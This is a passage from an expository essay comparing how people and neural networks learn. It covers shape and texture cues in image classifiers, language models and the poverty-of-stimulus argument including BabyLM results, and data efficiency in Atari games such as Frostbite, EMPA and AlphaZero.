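Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They cut photographs into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the color. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the results, and this time the people chose from written category names. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that the people and each network retained. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

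| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50 badly and smoothing did little harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts. This is good evidence against a pure texture account, but smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so its accuracy might hold up less well on harder pictures.

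Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues classed a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would count some of the same information as local shape. Under either definition, the older networks depended on small-scale detail more than people do, and better training reduced the difference.

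A stricter test of whether networks recognize whole shapes uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both objects, so it cannot succeed from the tiles alone. With nine categories, random guessing gets both right once in 81 tries on average.

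The best of the 86 networks came close to human scores. A standard vision transformer trained on labels recognized 24 percent of the pairs, while SigLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, recognized 78 percent, although the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference here. One version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, recognized 61 percent. So networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts without an engineer specifying the parts, and DINOv2 did it without human descriptions. This weakens the capability claim for object recognition, but we can conclude little from it about data efficiency, because these networks trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains.

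### Errors or valid predictors

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. They can fairly be called errors, since they correspond to nothing useful in the data. Training a second network on the altered pictures is therefore a way to test whether they exploit a flaw specific to the first network or a real pattern in the data.

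People can sometimes see the cues too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of the images.

Whether it is a mistake for a network to rely on a predictive pattern depends on what the network is used for. If new photographs come from the same source as the training data, a faint pattern that predicts the correct label 95 percent of the time is a better guide than ears that predict it 90 percent of the time. A network that uses the faint pattern will deservedly score higher on a conventional test with held-out photographs.

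The difference matters when conditions change. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has altered each picture in the worst way permitted. In the cat-and-dog example, an attacker who can make tiny changes to the pixels might flip the faint pattern whenever it is right. The pattern would then always indicate the wrong label, and its average product with the label would fall from 0.9 to −1. The same changes would leave the ears at 0.8.

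Conditions can also change without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9 percent of ordinary pictures but only 16.4 percent of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0 percent on those and 82.6 percent on ordinary photographs, without further training on the photographs. It had started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which may account for part of the second score. It still handled both kinds of picture well, though it was less accurate than the standard network on ordinary ones.

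Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying on shape makes networks more robust in general. In their experiments, the network trained on repainted pictures did better than the standard network on most distortions, but not on blur. On a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and several types of noise, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures lowered the score to 69.3. The benefit may therefore have come from more varied training rather than shape bias itself.

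A human-like preference for shape would also be the wrong bias for some tasks. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of images and found that it relied more on texture in satellite pictures and more on color in several sets of medical images. Fields and residential areas differ more in texture than in outline, so a network that ignored texture would discard much of the evidence. It is harder to judge whether a network should rely on color. Suppose it detects a disease from the color of a tissue sample. If the disease causes the color, the network should work at another hospital, but if the color comes from the first hospital's stain or camera, it may fail there. The correlation in the training data looks the same in both cases, so someone has to know how the images were made to tell which is likely.

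### When a person has to check

A predictor that works in every relevant condition can still cause trouble if a person has to approve its decisions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" because of the faint pattern, and an explanation program highlights the ears. The person would find this explanation convincing, but it would be false. An accurate explanation would point to the pattern, which the person could not evaluate. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations of a network that relies on such features cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. They conclude that researchers need to build human priors into training.

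*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable networks use features that people find easier to understand, using six vision transformers. Two had learned from labels, and four were foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data for many later uses. The researchers extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

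Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active in them, and an artificial picture designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger of the two label-trained networks scored 86. The four foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features also agreed less with one another and matched the pictures less well. Participants felt surest about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score of all.

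DINOv2 and SigLIP had the two lowest clicking scores, although both did well at recognizing rearranged tiles. Recognizing whole shapes as people do evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's features will be understandable to people. This gives the communication claim some support, but only indirectly, because Colin and colleagues measured whether people understood individual features, not whether they could catch a network's wrong decisions.

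Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability does not depend on capability, but their data cannot rule out a trade-off between the two. With only six networks, a correlation would have to be very strong to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and performance ranged from −0.48 to −0.77 for classifying pictures and for marking out regions in them, so better networks tended to be harder to understand. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero.

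Features were, however, easier to understand in networks where each feature responded to a small area of the picture, and in networks that grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. Colin and colleagues suggest training networks to have both properties, using human similarity judgments for the second. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 on the clicking task, compared with 71 for DINOv2. The higher score is encouraging, but the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local features.

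## Language: what can be learned from text

People chose the categories in ImageNet but not the pixels, so networks could find predictive patterns that people never use. People produce text, however, following a grammar and describing a world they share, so a network that only predicts text may have to learn some of the structure they put there. Researchers disagree about how much it learns, and about what its success implies about how children learn language from far fewer words.

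### What it takes to predict the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. In training, the penalty is the surprisal of the actual next word, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 after "The keys to the cabinet", and "are" comes next, the penalty is 1 bit; at 0.9, it is about 0.15 bits. Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A model that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words.

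The nearest noun in the example, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that only counts which words tend to follow each other will favor "is". To predict "are" reliably, it has to connect the verb with "keys", however many words come between them. Meaning helps too, since a model that encodes what heat does to ice cream can more easily finish "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had..."

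But learning a rule improves a model's predictions only where the rule matters. If getting a certain construction wrong adds one bit to the loss, and the construction appears in one sentence out of 500, then learning the rule lowers the average loss by 0.002 bits per sentence. A language model can therefore predict very well and still lack part of the structure behind its data, as the network trained on routes through Manhattan did.

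### The argument from thin input

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued since the 1960s that children hear too little to work out a grammar without built-in help. English questions are the standard example. A child who hears "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?" could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. For "The man who is tall is happy", the first rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" and the second gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Sentences that show which rule is right make up less than 0.1 percent of what adults say to children, by one count, yet children consistently follow the second rule from about age four and a half.

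*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lays out the argument as follows. A child has to find the right generalization among many. The input is finite, noisy and compatible with most of the candidates, but children reliably arrive at the right one. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do that. The conclusion is that children must have biases specific to language.

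The argument is right that children need some bias, since every learner does. Its last step is weaker, because people's failure to see how a general-purpose learner could succeed doesn't show that none could. A working example would refute that step. It is also unclear how scarce the relevant input is. In the text that Yang and colleagues assembled, the deciding sentences made up 0.22 percent, which is still 2,200 in every million.

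Early neural networks seemed to confirm the argument. In 2018, researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned to move the first auxiliary. Later, researchers trained models on the same data to predict the text instead, and these models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Evidently, what a learner gets from a set of sentences also depends on its training task.

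Large models now handle such cases well. GPT-5.4, a commercial model that Yang and colleagues used to check their test, scored above 90 percent on every type of item. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn these distinctions from text. But the argument is about the amount of language a child hears, and GPT-5.4 was trained on vastly more.

### Child-sized training

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million, while large models train on trillions, as Griffiths and colleagues note. At 10 million words a year, a person would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion. Children also see what people are talking about, but blind children learn language too, so sight cannot fully explain how children learn from so many fewer words.

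Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits entrants in the 2026 "Strict" track to 100 million words and those in "Strict-Small" to 10 million. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model scores a point if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent on average.

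The best result reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) came from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent, and their pooled judgments score 96 percent.

GPT-BERT's training gave it advantages that children don't have. It learned partly by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, and the rules allowed any number of passes through its training text. The organizers have since limited those passes. Under the 2026 rules, described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a model may process up to 100 million words in Strict-Small and 1 billion in Strict, counting repeats, enough for ten passes through a full-sized corpus.

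Scores under the new limits are lower. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the May 6, 2026 leaderboard was 80.75 percent, in the Strict track. In July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reported Strict-Small scores of 71.2 percent for its own small model, 65.2 percent for the organizers' GPT-2 (a plain next-word predictor), and 71.7 percent for a version of GPT-BERT. Fewer passes through the training text probably explain part of the drop, since the organizers had found that extra passes improved the 2024 models.

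BLiMP scores also overstate how capable these models are. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP but remained behind it and behind people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. The models are weaker still on world knowledge. On a test of choosing which of two statements fits a described situation, where guessing gets 50 percent, the highest Strict score was 59.5 percent when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) went to press. Models seem to learn common grammar from this amount of text much better than they learn what the sentences are about.

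Making training more like childhood has not helped much. Many entrants have presented simple text before complex text, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit when people chose the order. They also cite models that scored the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. They infer from such results that the models and children learn in different ways. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because BLiMP mostly tests constructions that appear in any kind of text.

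### The rare constructions

The argument from thin input depends on constructions that children seldom hear. Yang and colleagues built a test, PoSH-Bench, around four of them. The first is the question rule. The second limits where question words can come from, allowing "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The third ties "herself" to the girl in "The boy said the girl likes herself". The fourth allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" would be the one laughing.

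The researchers trained transformers on transcribed speech and simple writing. They removed the sentences that directly favor the correct rule over its rival from the smaller collections, so models trained on those collections had only indirect evidence, such as related constructions. They left the 100-million-word collection intact. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the models preferred the grammatical sentence, alongside the result for the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

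| | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on question words | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Question rule | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues stress that every score at 10 million words is above chance, and conclude that transformers can extract structure from indirect evidence alone. Some of the scores don't support that conclusion. They also tested a model that predicts each word from the previous four and cannot represent a clause. Trained on the same 10 million words, it scored 77.4 percent on "wanna" and 60.7 percent on the question rule, as good as the transformer or better. The transformer did better on the other two rules, by about 10 points on question words and 7 on "herself", so the case for structure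 is stronger there.

Children know all four rules by about age six, and some of the rules by three or four. The transformers failed most clearly on the question rule, because they did no better on it with more text. Putting the deciding sentences back also made little difference, so a lack of direct evidence can't be the whole problem. The hardest questions contained clauses like "who the boy did see", which children also master late.

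The kind of text matters as well as the amount. The original GPT-2 failed on "wanna", probably because people rarely write the word. Yang and colleagues say their child-like text was also better than Wikipedia for the question rule, but in their results Wikipedia scored higher at every dataset size, for example 60.4 percent against 51.9 percent at 100 million words.

They then tried three biases that might make a network learn more like a child. They trained one model on nested brackets before English, steered another to connect words according to grammatical structure, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training. The biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rare constructions.

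Some researchers argue that language models refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues reply that the small models don't, because models still need far more text than a person encounters to score well on every test. They add that the small models' failures don't prove the need for an innate grammar, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed. Wilcox (2025), presenting the first BabyLM results for its organizers, is more optimistic, holding that models can learn robust generalizations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by a process that is plausible for people. Both positions fit the evidence. General-purpose networks learn a lot from about as many words as a child hears, which weakens the case for a detailed innate grammar, but they still need more data than children for the hardest cases. This supports the claim that children learn more efficiently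 from data, but it doesn't show which biases they have.

### Through one child's eyes

Learning what words refer to is a different task from learning grammar, and a learner given only text never sees the things that words refer to. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* in *Science*. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1 percent of his waking hours.

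Their network learned to give similar internal numbers to a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and dissimilar numbers to mismatched frames and words. When the researchers then gave it a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, it picked the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It could also match some words to photographs of unfamiliar objects, though less reliably.

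The network had no built-in notion of an object or of what a speaker intends, so simple association can account for some early word learning. But the test mainly covered names for visible things, and the network learned from written transcripts, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

More video has not yet closed the gap. The BabyView project, also from 2024, collected 493 hours of video from multiple children. Networks improved with more of this footage but remained worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially at vision. In BabyLM's picture-and-text track, no entry beat the organizers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the vision tasks, against 49.7 for the better of the organizers' models. The organizers suspect that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

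### Languages that no one speaks

Chomsky and others had said that language models can learn any pattern as easily as a human language. If that were true, their success with English would reveal little about why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by altering English so that it worked unlike any known language and training small GPT-2 models on the results.

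Some of the languages shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or in a fixed order set by the sentence's length. Others reversed part of the sentence. A third group replaced the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural with a separate marker four words after the verb, so a learner had to count words to place it. The rules of human grammars involve phrases and clauses but do not seem to depend on counting words.

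The researchers tracked perplexity on new sentences during training. High perplexity on randomly shuffled text means little, because no learner can predict the order. Perplexity is more informative for fixed shuffling, because anyone who knows the rule can restore the original sentence. The shuffled text therefore contains exactly as much information as English, and an ideal learner would eventually predict both equally well. If a network does worse on the shuffled version, the cause must be its own biases or limits on its training.

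English was easier to learn than all the altered versions, although the counting languages were only slightly harder. The probable reason is a bias toward information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. Human languages largely have this property, and shuffling destroys it.

Later studies found less consistent results. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to 12 languages. GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but it learned some altered languages more easily than other real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most languages and their impossible counterparts about equally easily. They concluded that the models lack the human biases that shape languages.

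These results rule out the claim that networks have no preference for human-like languages, but the preference is weak and depends on how the language is altered. People's preference may also be weak. In a 2003 experiment, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. But adults can treat the rules as a puzzle to solve, so the experiment doesn't show what an infant would do.

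### What linguists can learn from the models

The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who were both co-authors of the *Mission: Impossible* study, have argued that language models cannot replace linguistic theories but should change how linguists think about learning. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, with a large set of commentaries. In 2026 they replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*

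Several critics, including Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, argued that language models are statistical and learn from strings of words, whereas human language rests on a mental system that builds nested structures. Chomsky had made a similar point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence whose word combinations are so improbable that the statistical models of the time could not tell it from an ungrammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a learner's input does not determine the form of what it learns. Children hear a continuous stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Whether a network builds nested structure can be tested by experiment, and researchers who examine and alter networks' internal numbers have found evidence that some do.

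The exchange over innateness was about Futrell and Mahowald's view that a network's biases are soft constraints, which enough evidence can overcome, rather than hard ones, which rule a grammar out. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz objected that every learner has hard constraints, since no network can represent a rule that a computer cannot calculate. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but call it trivial, because such limits leave an enormous range of grammars open, and a network's biases within that range largely determine what it learns, as they did on a tiny scale in the network with two weights.

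The reply successfully counters the view that learning a language requires narrow, all-or-nothing grammatical constraints, but it is not an argument against innate biases in general. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge this, allowing that a child's soft constraints might be both innate and specific to language.

Philip Resnik raised a more serious difficulty by imagining aliens who learned to write our languages by reading everything people had ever written. If scientists could examine the aliens' brains, he asked, why would they expect to find the same mechanisms as in ours? Two systems can produce the same behavior in different ways. Sharks can find prey by sensing electric fields, for example, while dolphins use echoes. The data gap makes the problem worse, because a learner with 10,000 times more text may not need whatever makes children efficient.

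Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark they could take apart, such as which parts of their theory apply to hunting in general and which only to echolocation. Similarly, a network can show that some piece of grammar is learnable without a bias that linguists had thought essential, and it can suggest mechanisms to look for in people. This is a good answer for claims about what is possible. But Resnik's objection still applies to claims about how children actually learn until someone tests the suggested mechanisms on children, and we should expect surprises because the models succeed and fail on different things than people do.

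Futrell and Mahowald also warn against treating the faults of current models as permanent. In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized an early network that learned English past tenses, largely because of the odd way it encoded sounds. They were right about the encoding, but later networks did not use it.

Some commentators objected that models trained only to predict text have no one to talk to and no goals. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this matters and expect training through interaction to help. In 2025, BabyLM added an interaction track, in which a larger model gives a small one feedback on its writing. The winning model learned from scores given to the stories it completed. It scored 54.4 on the language tasks, while the organizers' best model trained on text alone scored 63.0, so this kind of feedback is not yet a substitute for training on text.

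## Games: how fast people and machines learn new ones

A language model learns from text people have written, but a game player has to produce its own data by acting. Games also make experience easy to count, in hours or moves, so they supply much of the evidence for the data-efficiency claim. The best-known comparison uses Frostbite, an Atari game that Lake and colleagues set as a challenge for machine learning.

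### Frostbite

In Frostbite, released in 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping across drifting ice floes before time runs out. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Water, bears and snow geese are fatal, and fish earn extra points. The player finishes a level by reaching the completed igloo, which takes planning several jumps ahead.

In 2015, DeepMind researchers published DQN, a network that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible action, DQN estimates how many points will follow. Suppose it estimates 150 points for a jump, but the jump earns 10 points and leads to a screen from which it estimates 200 more. A better estimate for the jump would have been 210 (ignoring a small discount on later points), so training adjusts the network's weights to move the estimate from 150 toward 210. DQN can learn this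 way without predicting what the next screen will look like. The researchers trained a new copy for each of 49 games, and DQN reached human level on 29.

Frostbite was not one of the 29 games. Lake and colleagues report that DQN played it for the equivalent of 924 hours, almost 500 times the two hours of practice a professional gamer had, and replayed each frame about eight more times, yet scored less than 10 percent of the professional's result. Later variants reached 83 and 96 percent, largely through better selection of which experiences to replay. But the variant that reached 83 percent was at 46 percent after 231 hours, 19 percent after 116 hours and below 3.5 percent after two hours, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play.

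Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped write the article, also tried the game after each had watched an expert on YouTube for about two minutes. The professional had averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 3,520 after about 5 minutes of play and 7,810 after 15, while Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after 5 minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The test was informal, with single scores from two people who had a theory about the game, but it fits the common experience that people understand the basics of a video game in minutes.

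Lake and colleagues were at least as interested in what players can do with what they learn as in how fast they learn it. They list other goals someone could adopt in Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by just a little. A person with a model of the game only has to plan for a different outcome. DQN has learned to estimate points, which is of little use once the goal changes, so it would need substantial retraining.

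One reviewer objected that people and DQN were not solving the same task, because only the people had years of related experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines should therefore face the same task as people, bringing rich prior knowledge to a new problem. That is a reasonable research goal, but the 500-fold difference still reflects what the professional already knew as well as how fast each side learns.

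### What two hours of play buys now

Researchers now often limit game-playing programs, called agents, to 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at about 1.85 hours of play per game. Scores are usually on a scale where random play is 0 and the human result is 100 percent. The human result still comes from the professional in the DQN study, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

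The table shows Frostbite scores after this amount of play. They come from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling*, which introduced EMERALD, and from *NASDAQ* (2026) and *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which each introduced an agent of the same name.

| Player | Points | Percent of the way from random to professional |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 4,335 | 100 |
| DreamerV3 | 3,377 | 78 |
| SPR | 2,862 | 66 |
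| MR.Q | 2,296 | 52 |
| STORM | 1,316 | 29 |
| DyMoDreamer | 722 | 15 |
| OC-STORM | 260 | 5 |
| EMERALD | 221 | 4 |
| Random play | 65 | 0 |

The best of these agents reach most of the professional's score in about the same practice time, though Lake and colleagues' figures for DQN come from a somewhat different test. DreamerV3 does this by learning to predict how the game will unfold and then practicing within those predictions. It builds a model of the game in that sense, but nobody gave it concepts such as "ice floe".

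The scores also vary a lot, for reasons that are hard to identify. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* lists DreamerV3 at 909 points rather than 3,377, probably because DreamerV3's developers revised the agent. In *NASDAQ*, the 95 percent range for one older method's average over five runs was 794 to 3,105. Giving an agent human-like categories has not reliably helped. OC-STORM, which adds explicit representations of objects to STORM, did much worse than STORM on Frostbite, although its average over all 26 games was higher.

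An agent can average above 100 percent without playing most games as well as the professional. EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first agent to beat the human mean and median with two hours of play, but it was ahead on only 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 414 points against the human 30.5, which is 1,432 percent on the usual scale. In Alien it scored 8 percent, so the average for those two games alone would be 720 percent. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) therefore uses the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the scores. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) claims "human-level Atari with human-level efficiency" in its subtitle, but its agent beat the human score on only 12 games.

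Two hours is also a lenient limit, because it is how long the professional practiced rather than how long a person needs. Ullman had 3,520 points after five minutes, so the remaining gap in learning speed is larger than it appears in the table.

Broad knowledge of the world does not automatically make a model good at games. *AtariBench* (2026) had general models that accept images play Atari games for 30 seconds at a time and compared them with agents trained on each game. The specialized agents came first on 14 of 16 games. They had already practiced those games, so the comparison doesn't measure learning speed.

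### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge by making that knowledge unusable. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and fetches a key to open a door. They redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish as fast as possible.

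| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects drawn as misleading things | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| The above empty-space version, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
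| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |

In the misleading version, coins and ice cream killed the player and the ladder looked like fire. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. When the researchers hid all the visual cues, people needed about 20 minutes and died 40 times on average. They wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay. Many of those who finished said they had just memorized the game.

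The players' routes show how the knowledge helped. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. People had been using what they knew about keys to work out what the game would reward before they had earned any reward.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike, matter more than knowing what keys and spikes do. The versions build on one another, so the total times, which seem to support this, include the effects of earlier changes. Hiding what objects were increased the time by 2.5 minutes, and disguising the empty space increased it by 2.9. After those changes, adding decoys to the plain blocks increased it by 3.4 minutes, and making the platforms all different increased it by 2.9. By these differences, the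 general expectations matter only slightly more than the specific ones.

The redrawn games might have been harder just because they were visually harder to process. To check, the researchers took a learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict and ran it on smaller versions of the games. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which tends to treat similar-looking things alike. The program, like the players, therefore relied on similar things looking alike.

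Human expectations can also make people play worse. In a tiny game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, all 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with a theory

If people learn games quickly because of their expectations, a machine that starts with similar expectations should learn at a similar speed. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a machine, EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. Every object was a plain colored block, so neither the people nor EMPA could recognize a key, for example, by its shape.

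At each step, EMPA receives a list of the objects, their colors and positions, and which ones are touching, so it does not have to interpret pixels. It also starts with a small language for describing games. A description specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. Contact can have any of 14 effects, such as destroying or picking up an object. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games, and EMPA has to find the one it is playing.

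EMPA weighs possible descriptions of a game using Bayes' rule. Suppose a blue block moves one square to the right on three turns in a row. If it is a projectile heading right, this was certain to happen. If it moves at random, choosing each turn among four directions and standing still, the probability was (1/5)^3, or 1 in 125. EMPA gives every description the same prior, so after three turns the projectile is 125 times more probable than the random mover. The uniform prior also means that EMPA's bias lies almost entirely in what its description language can express. EMPA can infer the rules for movement, contact and endings largely separately, so it doesn't have to compare whole games one by one.

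EMPA needs even less evidence to learn contact rules, because it assumes that objects of the same kind always behave the same way. If the player's block touches one red block and dies, EMPA treats all red blocks as deadly from then on.

To learn the remaining rules, EMPA creates contact between kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. If it has never touched a yellow block that lies behind a wall of boxes, it will plan a long route to the block, even though touching it earns no points. It plans by simulating possible moves in the most probable version of the game so far. It gives simulated moves extra credit if they complete part of a goal or bring the player closer to one, and drops sequences of moves that lead to nothing new. Once it works out how to win, it uses the same planner to try to win.

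In the game Bait, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, then use the key to leave. EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN, an improved DQN, took 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and had not solved the rest after a million.

The researchers scored each player by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. A player who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower. On this measure, EMPA was between ten times worse and ten times better than people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times worse than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times worse on 45.

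To learn a game quickly, a person or machine has to choose useful things to observe as well as learn quickly from each observation. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with random moves but kept its model of the game, it failed on many games, often because it never saw what winning required.

This is strong evidence that the right starting knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of experience a learner needs. But EMPA's language is a subset of the one the games were written in. EMPA therefore started with information about what sorts of rules to look for, and there is no guarantee that this would be possible in the real world. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the environment fits the language less well. They also do not claim that the knowledge has to be built in, and suggest that other researchers try to get a network to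 learn it.

### What AlphaZero was given

AlphaZero started with the exact rules of its game and a way to look ahead, rather than EMPA's general language for games. It looks ahead with tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero learned the rest by playing itself. For any position, its network estimates which moves are worth considering and who is likely to win, and the search uses both estimates. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess this way, so its success is not evidence of data efficiency.

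The search matters a great deal in play as well as in training. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that learned only Go, put the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which is based on players' results. The network choosing moves without search was rated 3,055, so it would almost never beat the full program.

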